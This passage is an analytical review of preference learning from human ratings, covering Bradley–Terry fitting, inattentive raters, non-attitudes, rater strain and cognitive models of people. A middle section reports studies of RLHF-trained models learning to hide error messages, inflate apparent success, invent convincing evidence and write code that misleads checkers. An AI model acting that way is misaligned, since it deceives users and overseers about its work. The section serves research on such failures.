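A learner can get the ranking wrong as well as the size of the gaps. Xing gives an example in which this happens even though most raters pick the better answer in every comparison. Answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. We can imagine that B and C share a layout, so C's mistakes are easy to see next to B, while A's layout makes it hard to compare with either.

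| Comparison | True gap | β | Log-odds | Raters who pick the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A with C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B with C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

A Bradley–Terry learner looks for one score per answer that fits all three results. When log-odds are small, its solution is close to ordinary least squares. Counting in units of 0.4, the log-odds are 1, 1 and 5. If C's score is zero and the other scores are a and b, the learner minimises

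(a − b − 1)² + (a − 1)² + (b − 5)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2 and 2b − a = 4, so a = 8/3 and b = 10/3. The learner ranks B above A, although A is the best answer and most raters preferred it to B. B's large win over C raises B's score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. The exact solution at these percentages is about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, so the order is still wrong.

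The result also depends on how often raters see each pair. In the least-squares version, A comes first if raters compare B with C less than a third as often as each of the other pairs. An engineer could therefore change which answer the model learns to imitate by changing only how often each pair appears.

No set of scores fits these three results exactly. If each answer had a single score, the gaps around a loop would cancel, because (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0. Here the log-odds around the loop add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Xing proves that, as long as the comparisons link all the answers, some set of scores fits them exactly if and only if the log-odds around every loop add up to zero. This test can detect a problem even when the majorities are not circular, as in this example, where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C.

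If β is the same everywhere and there are no defaults, every loop adds up to zero and the learner recovers the true values up to scale. But ratings can pass this test and still mislead the learner. Suppose confidence makes an answer more appealing to raters by the same amount in every comparison. Every loop still adds up to zero, but the learner's scores include the raters' preference for confidence. The test also requires at least three linked answers, so it cannot be used on a request for which raters saw only two.

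### What more ratings can and cannot settle

A more flexible learner would not solve the problem, because different combinations of value, attention and default produce the same ratings. Under each combination in the table, 62% of raters would pick A over B.

| True value of A minus B | β | Default towards A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.25 | 1 |

In the last row, B is the better answer. Xing proves that any set of true values can explain any set of comparison results, given suitable defaults. This is a narrower version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and it arises even without perverse planners if raters like some layouts and skim some answers.

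If there are no defaults, the majority in each comparison shows which answer is better, though not by how much. A learner that knew there were no defaults could therefore read the correct order of A, B and C from the majorities, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit got that order wrong.

Even then, low attention makes ratings expensive. Suppose a learner knows β, knows that there is no default, and knows that A is either better than B by δ or worse by δ. To keep its chance of error at or below α, it needs at least

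n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (βδ × tanh(βδ/2))

ratings, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to βδ/2 when βδ is small. For a 5% error and δ = 1, that is at least 4 ratings at β = 1 and at least 325 at β = 0.1. These are minimums for any method. A simple majority vote would need 11 ratings in the first case and nearly 1,100 in the second. At β = 0, no number is enough.

A tenth of the attention therefore requires nearly a hundred times as many ratings. If a company could pay raters ten times as much to read ten times as carefully, it would spend much less overall for the same result. This assumes that β rises in proportion to the raters' effort, which Xing's theory does not establish.

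### Loops in real votes

Xing searched votes from Chatbot Arena for loops that do not cancel. Visitors to this website compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The original data contained 57,477 comparisons among 64 models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models.

The analysis splits the log-odds into a part that a single score per model can explain and a cyclic part that such scores cannot explain. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared size. Some of that would arise by chance, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which each model had a single score. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and was rarely as high as in the real votes (p = 0.008).

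This is fairly good evidence that one score per model does not fully describe the votes, although counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06. The misfit is also small and would hardly matter for a leaderboard that only has to rank models roughly.

The evidence that limited attention causes the loops is much weaker, as Xing acknowledges. The data combine votes from many people on many kinds of request, which can produce loops even if every voter reads carefully. One model may win on coding while another wins on poetry, and different pairs of models may have received different mixtures of requests. Xing found the largest excess of loops for coding requests, which are hard to check, but the result was not statistically significant. There was no excess for mathematics, which fits the theory poorly because a wrong step in a proof is also easy to miss.

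### Ratings without a preference behind them

Xing assumes that each rater has a deliberative preference, even if it shows only faintly in their ratings. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption, drawing on survey research going back to 1964. That year, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People with no opinion give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

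Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum. Non-attitudes are at one end and reveal nothing about a person's values. *Constructed preferences* are in the middle. People form them on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so they reveal something about values but change with the wording or the occasion. Genuine preferences are at the other end and stay fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings. Faulty measurement, as when a rater misunderstands the task, is a separate category.

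Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in two public datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. They classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages apply only to ratings already known to be inconsistent, and the classification relied partly on the researchers' view of which exchanges a person could reasonably have a preference about.

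In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful requests were. When the same person scored two wordings of the same request, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, which suggests that such errors are not random and that averaging over many raters would not remove them. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

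That is a large effect for what looks like routine data cleaning, but the filtered verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who scores almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select people who find everything alarming. Raters can also be consistent about the wrong thing. One who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean comforting can both pass every consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained reward model.

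They also consider whether the raters were inattentive, but point out that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation, but it doesn't make limited attention in Xing's sense less likely. A conscientious rater who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor could easily miss the danger in one wording and see it in another.

A third possible explanation for an even split is therefore that the raters have no preference. Giving them more time should help if a difference is hidden, but if they have no preference, it may only encourage them to invent one.

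Other evidence suggests that people are not strongly committed to their ratings. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between pieces of text, and the participants missed 91% of the swaps. They may have forgotten the unfamiliar texts, so this does not prove that they had no preference when they chose. Wu also found that when half the training labels were corrupt, using the reward model to select answers worked no better than picking at random, as we would expect if those labels were reversed. More worryingly, the reward model's own scores kept rising, so an engineer watching them would not have detected the problem.

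### When many raters shift together

Raters' judgements may also change with their working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters who spend long periods on distressing material may come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. In Xing's formula, this preference would be a default that depends on the rater's state.

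Suppose raters do 20% of their work under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the more soothing of two otherwise equal answers. Across all ratings, the soothing answer wins 53% of the time instead of 50%, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions will not remove the difference. The reward model then scores the soothing answer about 0.12 higher.

Training can then enlarge this advantage. Engineers usually penalise a language model for moving far from its original behaviour. Under the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of the soothing answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

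The judgements of raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting content may also drift in the same direction. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure, though no larger, and checking whether raters agree with each other would not reveal the shift.

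So far this is a hypothesis with no results. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that most evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and little comes directly from people who compare AI answers. They make five predictions, including that the preference for soothing answers will grow with exposure to distressing content. Testing that prediction requires companies' private records of who rated what and when.

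Outsiders can carry out one part of this work, an audit of finished models. The audit uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. It measures features such as how early an answer offers validation and how soon it moves on to practical help. The hypothesis predicts a change mostly in answers to people in distress, whereas training that made a model warmer in general should make all its answers warmer. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of one open model. Even a positive result would not show that strained raters caused the change, because a company might have chosen that style deliberately.

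### What models learn from raters who miss things

Errors in ratings do more harm once a model trains on them, because the model can learn to cause such errors. Two 2024 papers examine this problem, one mainly in theory and the other with human evaluators.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what an AI system did. In its main example, an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a program, the assistant may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the failure.

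As an illustration, suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, no attempt 0, a visible failure −3 and a hidden failure −5. Half of all attempts succeed. The user is trusting, so when the log doesn't mention the program, she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
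| Tries, and shows any error | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.5 |

If a learning algorithm assumes that the human rater sees everything, it will train the assistant to hide errors. This happens even though her ratings accurately reflect her beliefs and nobody intended to teach deception. If she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 60%, she would rate showing errors higher than hiding them, and the problem would disappear.

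Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If a successful installation leaves no message, a suspicious user may assume that the assistant skipped it. The assistant can then earn better ratings by producing long logs, even though she dislikes reading them. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

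Lang and colleagues call these behaviours *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*, and prove that at least one must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best to the rater is not the best. For the proof, they assume that what happened completely determines what the rater sees. They also assume unlimited ratings from a rater who is Boltzmann-rational given her beliefs, which they regard as optimistic.

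Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for a similar effect in people. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes per question and ten per program to judge whether answers and programs from before and after training were correct. These people did not supply the ratings used in training. For the questions, the reward came either from a model trained on judgements in the same task or from one trained on general Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, it came from two simple tests chosen to imitate how people check code.

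| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers people accepted before training | Wrong answers people accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers became barely more correct, if at all. People used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so they were not trying less hard. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people had time to write.

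Many readers took this as a demonstration that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found reasons to doubt this. The training program cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

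Chandna and colleagues repeated the version that used general votes, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign that the model was earning higher rewards for worse answers. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as rewards rose. The cuts therefore explain why the model learned so little, but may not be the only reason for the original result.

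They tested one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study, so they did not show that the original measurements of people were wrong. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. This defence has some merit, because a reward model without the passage resembles a rater who has no time to read it. But a training setup in which nobody can check the answers shows what happens when β is close to zero, and reveals little about how often ordinary training comes near that point.

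Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence of this incentive. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction score, a 48% increase, while every kind of misleading language the researchers measured became more common. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 10% and empty rhetoric by about 6%.

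### Correcting for what raters missed

If a learner knew what each rater believed, it could treat her rating as a judgement of the behaviour she thought she saw. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where standard training had failed, and it produced the best behaviour in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the ratings did not contain enough information to determine which behaviour was best.

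Some differences are invisible to the user. For example, a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant was prepared to hide errors. Her ratings show how she values the two cases on average, but not whether she would mind the hiding. Even a learner with a perfect model of her beliefs could conclude that she likes the hiding.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the idea more practical by describing beliefs in terms of *features*, the broad properties of behaviour that a person cares about. It describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought the hand was holding a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A learner that modelled this illusion could treat their approval as evidence that they wanted the hand to hold the ball.

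The ratings then determine what the person values if her beliefs about what she sees vary enough to cover every possible combination of features. If every video that seems to show a grasp also seems to show a quick one, the learner cannot tell whether she likes the grasp or the speed. Lang and Forré suggest building the belief model from the internal representations of a large AI model, since nobody can list all the features a person uses. Their work is theoretical, and they have not tested this.

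Without any such model of beliefs, the method in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lowers β for individual picks that a language model flags as likely to be biased. This gives the learner outside information about reliability, which Xing shows it cannot get from ratings alone. The table shows how often trained models gave the sound answer on the larger of the paper's two question sets. Before any of this training, the model gave it 42.4% of the time.

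| Biased labels for each sound one | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted for each pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for each sound one, other fixed values of β did just as badly. We would expect this from the theory, because changing a single β does not change the ranking.

These large gains may be due as much to the judge's knowledge as to the human model, since a judge that recognised the biased answer in a pair had in effect found the sound one. Results for individual biases fit this explanation. The trained model improved on the fixed-β version by more than 80 percentage points for biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point where the judge was close to guessing.

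The method should therefore work best on flaws that an AI judge can easily spot but tired or hurried people tend to miss. It offers little protection against flaws the judge also misses, and a judge with a mistaken idea of bias could discount ratings that people had thought about carefully.

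## Should the model of people be written by hand or learned from data?

A judge that recognises biased picks adds knowledge that the ratings lack, as does any other model of people. Engineers can obtain such a model in three ways. They can write it from theory, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did for planners with small search budgets. They can train a neural network on people's behaviour to learn how people turn wants into actions. Or they can take the model's form from cognitive science and estimate its parameters from data, as Jacob and colleagues did for how far people search.

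A hand-written model leaves out whatever its designer did not think of. Learning the model from data avoids this but still requires assumptions, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is consistent with any reward function, given a suitable planner. These assumptions may be weaker than those in a hand-written model.

### Learning how someone plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, studied how weak those assumptions could be. They used a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose structure mimics repeated use of the Bellman equation. Given a map and the reward on each square, it predicts the action a person would take from each square. Training on someone's behaviour adjusts how the network plans. To infer rewards, the learner holds the network fixed and changes the rewards until the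 predicted actions match the person's.

Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way on similar maps. This is not enough to work out what the person wants, because someone who always seeks the worst outcome also plans the same way everywhere. They therefore tried adding two further assumptions, one at a time.

One assumption was that the learner knows the rewards for some tasks. It learned how the person plans from 7,000 maps with the rewards marked, then inferred the rewards on another 1,000. The other assumption was that the person is close to optimal. Here the learner first trained a network to copy a perfect planner on 7,000 simulated maps, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour on 8,000 maps with no rewards marked.

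The people were simulated and moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares in each grid carried a reward or a penalty, and a move sometimes sent the person sideways. One simulated person planned perfectly. The other five were a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, someone short-sighted, someone overconfident that moves would go as intended, and someone underconfident about this. Each of the six also had a version that made random Boltzmann errors.

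The table shows the average result for each group of six. The score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would earn by acting on the inferred rewards.

| How the learner modelled planning | People without random errors | People with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to copy a perfect planner | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to copy a Boltzmann-rational planner | 75% | 85% |
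| Network that learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learned by assuming the person is near-optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation for a near-perfect planner | 96% | 48% |

Both ways of learning the planner did well in both groups, while each fixed assumption did clearly worse in one of them. But for people without random errors, learning the planner did no better than assuming perfect planning with the same kind of network, and the exact calculation beat both. Even when the person was a perfect planner, the learned networks recovered only 86 to 87% of the reward, compared with 98% for the exact calculation. The network only approximated planning, and its errors distorted the inferred rewards.

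Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support that only for people who make no random errors. For people who do make them, the exact calculation did badly because it allowed for almost no noise, and Shah and colleagues did not test one that allowed for the right amount. Their advice to look for a middle ground between flexible learning and known biases still seems sound, and it fits Chan and colleagues' finding that knowing only the type of bias often helps.

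### Better predictions, worse rewards

Shah and colleagues also tried leaving out the step in which the network first copies a perfect planner. Of all the learners, the resulting one predicted behaviour best, correctly predicting 72% of the perfect planner's actions on new maps with the same rewards but different walls. Yet planning with the rewards it inferred obtained only 2.6% of the available reward. The exact calculation predicted 26% of the actions but recovered 98% of the reward.

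Part of this contrast arises because several moves on the maps are often equally good, so a learner can identify exactly where someone is heading and still predict the wrong next step. The 2.6% has a more general cause. The flexible learner didn't have to put the person's wants in the rewards and her habits in the planner, so it could predict well with almost any division between them.

Habits make it easy to predict people without understanding them. A model that always predicted that returning customers in California's insurance marketplace would keep their plans would have been right 82% of the time, with no information about whether they liked those plans.

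### Borrowing a model of comparison

Psychologists have studied for decades how the list of options affects a choice. Suppose 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. A travel agent then adds a third option, London without the coffee, and the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40%. The Boltzmann rule with fixed values cannot produce this rise.

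In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues built a preference learner around a cognitive model that explains such shifts without any change in what people want. In this model, a person has a rough impression of how much she would like each option. She also compares the options feature by feature, such as on price or rating, and sometimes makes mistakes. She then chooses the option with the highest expected value given both kinds of evidence. In the example, she can't easily tell whether Paris beats London, but London with coffee clearly beats London without it. That win is some evidence that London with coffee is a good option, so her estimate of its value rises.

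A learner cannot observe these impressions and comparisons, so it would have to average over every possible set of them, which is too slow. De Peuter and colleagues instead trained two neural networks on simulated choices. One estimates the expected value of each option from the person's noisy evidence. The other uses those estimates to learn how likely each choice is for someone with given wants and noise levels. The learner can then search for the wants and noise levels that best explain real choices.

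De Peuter and colleagues tested this on people's choices among hotels, voting districts, alternative-fuel cars and rental properties. The comparison models included the Bradley–Terry model, extended to longer lists where necessary, and the Linear Context Logit. The latter is a statistical model in which the importance of each feature shifts with the average features of the options on display. It learns these shifts from data without a theory of why they occur. They also combined the Linear Context Logit with their own model. The combination's prediction error was 1 to 6% lower than Bradley–Terry's, and it predicted best on every dataset except the cars, where the Linear Context Logit alone predicted best.

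The data on voting districts allowed a rarer test. People had picked the more compact of two districts many times, and small groups had separately ranked six larger sets of districts, so the values the learner inferred from the pairs could be compared with the rankings. In the table, agreement is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Human model | Prediction error on unseen choices | Agreement with separate rankings |
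|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 3,432 | 0.16 |
| Linear Context Logit | 3,305 | 0.29 |
| Cognitive model | 3,371 | 0.62 |
| Cognitive model combined with Linear Context Logit | 3,276 | 0.53 |

If there are no ties, an agreement of 0.62 means the two rankings put 81% of pairs in the same order, compared with 58% for 0.16. The Linear Context Logit predicted choices better than the cognitive model but was much worse at inferring the values behind them. Shah and colleagues found the same gap between predicting choices and inferring values, but this result comes from real people's data.

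The rankings are an imperfect check because they also came from people and may share some of the errors in the pairwise choices. They also concern compactness, which is a judgement about shapes rather than something people want for themselves. Before making this comparison, De Peuter and colleagues steered the noise levels towards plausible values and found that step essential, so some of the improvement came from what they already knew about the model. That is consistent with a method designed to use knowledge from psychology, but copying the equations alone would not guarantee the same result.

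The model also needs a fixed number of options, each described by a list of features. De Peuter and colleagues point out that applying it directly to a language model's answers would ignore the work of reading and interpreting them. Raters are most likely to miss something at that stage.

### Language models expect people to be rational

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people, so an engineer might ask one what a person would do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested this on 9,831 choices people had already made between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. When asked to predict the choices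 of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave answers closer to what the humans had done.

They also asked models to infer preferences by judging how strongly each of 47 choices suggested that someone liked a particular sweet. Taking that sweet instead of two others, for example, suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and both were close to the ranking that comes from inverting the Boltzmann rule.

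People also expect others to be more rational than they are. A language model's guesses about what someone wants may therefore seem right to the people checking them, because the model and the checkers make the same mistake. The test with sweets does not show how people or language models would judge the woman on the slow road, because every option was in plain view and there was nothing to overlook. Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models to match people's expectations and their behaviour, and a preference learner needs the model of behaviour.

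Those experiments used models from 2024, and later evidence is mixed. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes testing language models on a game in which each player picks a number and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and everyone reasons without limit, they all choose zero. Real players usually stop after a step or two of reasoning, so zero tends to lose. The language models overestimated their opponents' reasoning and played "too smart" to win. They included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to Audacy's *Study indicates AI thinks humans are smarter than we actually are*, so the problem had not disappeared by 2025.

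Models trained to reason may be especially prone to it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that they maximise expected gains by default, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compared 20 models on risky choices, identified training in mathematical reasoning as a key difference between reasoning models and conversational ones. However, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, though often rational ones in tasks about beliefs. These three studies mostly concern how models themselves choose. They are only indirect evidence of how useful a model is for representing people, because a model could choose rationally and still predict people's errors correctly.

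Language models can't yet reliably supply the reasons behind people's choices. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026), reasons drawn from people's own explanations best predicted whether they would buy a product, while reasons that language models made up for them often made the predictions worse.

### A language model trained on ten million choices

More training may correct a language model's mistaken assumptions about how people choose. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes *Centaur*, a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B that was further trained on 160 psychology experiments written out in ordinary language. The data contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Training left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total.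 It took about five days on a single graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data had not been used to train it. Its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models designed for the individual experiments. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. It predicted choices better than the cognitive models in every experiment but one.

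That comparison was somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. Researchers normally fit such models to each person separately, but here the models were tested on people they had not been fitted to, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur was also given all of a person's earlier choices in the same experiment. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in these sequences of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one.

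*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested how much Centaur's predictions depend on the description of the task. It took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the list of earlier choices left, it still beat them on two. However, it did significantly better with the full text, so it used at least some of the task information.

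This weakness matters more for learning preferences than for forecasting, because a model of people is useful for inferring what someone wants only if its predictions change in the right way when the assumed wants change. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the phone customer cares more about price or about data. She could describe the customer to Centaur each way and get the probability of the customer's latest choice under each description. If Centaur gives 64% both times because it is mostly continuing a pattern, Bayes' rule leaves the learner's belief unchanged.

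Namazova and colleagues found a related problem when they let Centaur make a series of choices by itself. In one task, the better of two options becomes the worse one after 50 rounds. People notice and switch, but in some runs Centaur never switched. In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task, but they compared total scores and a fitted measure of exploration. Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur chose the better option over the rounds.

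Centaur also lacks some of the limits that a model of people should represent. In tests by the psychologist Jeffery Bowers, reported in Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, it recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. It therefore can't be trusted to predict what a person would forget in a situation unlike its training data.

Language models already have a smaller role in preference learning, such as flagging biased picks in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*.

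### Data, transparency and unfamiliar situations

Learning someone's planner from scratch takes far more data than a person could supply. Shah and colleagues' learner needed each simulated person's action for every square of 8,000 maps. Centaur pools data from 60,000 people, but it learns how people in general behave. De Peuter and colleagues' model already contains several known effects of context, so it has less to learn about each individual. They chose 25 informative questions for each of 75 people from the property study and looked up the recorded answers. From the first answer onwards, their model predicted each person's remaining choices significantly better than the other models did. The Linear Context Logit, which had predicted almost as well when it had hundreds of answers per person, did much worse with so few answers.

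Designers can also learn part of a model while keeping it readable. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studied people deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. Its model learns a separate rule for how each person treats each feature, such as the number of dependents, then adds up the results and uses a rule such as Bradley–Terry to predict the choice. In two studies with 55 people in all, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with 89 to 90% for a standard logistic model. Its benefit was showing how each person decided. For example, one participant cared a great deal about whether a patient had any dependents but little about how many, and considered the years of life gained only for patients without dependents.

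People can read such a rule and object to it, which nobody can do with Centaur's billions of parameters. But the rule alone does not show why the participant ignored the number of dependents. She may believe that one child matters as much as four, or she may have been saving effort. The model also assumes that the order of the options makes no difference, so it cannot represent a rater who favours whichever option comes first.

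In unfamiliar situations, neither hand-written nor learned models are consistently better. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a three-option game that was not in its training data, although similar two-option games were. Centaur typically gave people's choices a probability of 66%, while the cognitive model gave them 38%, hardly better than the 33% of a random guess. Namazova and colleagues found the reverse with a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. A cognitive model designed for that test predicted people better than Centaur and behaved more like them. Centaur kept using old rules and stopped following new ones far more often than people do.

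## Can better questions replace a better model of the person?

All of these models estimate afterwards what a person overlooked. An engineer could instead help people overlook less, or record how they reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Either approach could add information that more ratings cannot supply. Xing showed that ratings alone cannot separate how much two answers differ from how closely the rater looked.

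### Timing a choice

Recording how long someone takes to choose costs almost nothing. Psychologists interpret these times with a *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person comparing A with B gathers evidence until she has enough to decide. Her running total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the gap in value, while random noise pushes it back and forth. She chooses A when the total reaches a threshold, a, and B when it reaches −a. A large gap therefore tends to produce a quick choice, and a small gap a slow one. If A is the better option,

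P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a × gap))

average decision time = (a / gap) × tanh(a × gap)

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a, so a cautious person, who sets a high threshold, chooses slowly but consistently. The second formula adds information that the choices lack, because a person's speed shows whether she is weighing a small difference carefully or a large one hastily. For the person who picks A over B 62% of the time, a gap of 0.5 with a β of 1 fits her picks exactly as well as a gap of 2 with a β of 0.25. But with the larger gap and the lower β, she would decide 16 times as fast.

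Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, calculated how much more precisely a learner can estimate rewards if it knows these response times. The last column of the table applies their formulas to someone with a threshold of 1 who answers the same question repeatedly.

| Value gap | How often she picks the better option | Average decision time | Choices needed without times for each one needed with them |
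|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

When a person picks the better option almost every time, we can barely tell from their choices whether it is three points better or four, but we can still tell from how quickly they choose. An online shop has this problem with customers who skip nearly every product it recommends.

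Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, found the same pattern. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three published datasets, then simulated a learner that had a fixed amount of the person's time to find her favourite option. Using response times reduced the learner's errors in all three datasets. Asking mainly about pairs of options that she values almost equally, where choices vary more, worked less well. People answer such questions slowly, and the learner does not know beforehand which pairs are close.

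The simulated people in both papers made decisions the way the learner assumed. Sawarni and colleagues used a public collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images for one test, but they simulated the choices and response times. So these results show that the calculation works if the drift-diffusion model is right, and that model is itself a model of how people decide.

Limited attention does the most harm when raters split almost evenly, but the largest gains from timing come elsewhere. The top row of the table shows that timing adds almost nothing for a near-even split if the learner already knows the threshold. It helps there mainly when the threshold is unknown, as with the person who might be skimming.

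### What slowness can mean

Xing analysed response times from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other each time. The average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when this gap was largest. A single choice carried about 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the gap, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The response time carried 0.035 bits, which is still small but adds up over thousands of choices. The same gap affected the most sensitive person's choices six times as strongly as the least sensitive person's, which is a wide range for a learner to cover with a single β.

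The experimenters also tracked people's eyes. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one full step in the gap. Xing notes that looking may influence the choice, or people may look longer at the bar they already favour.

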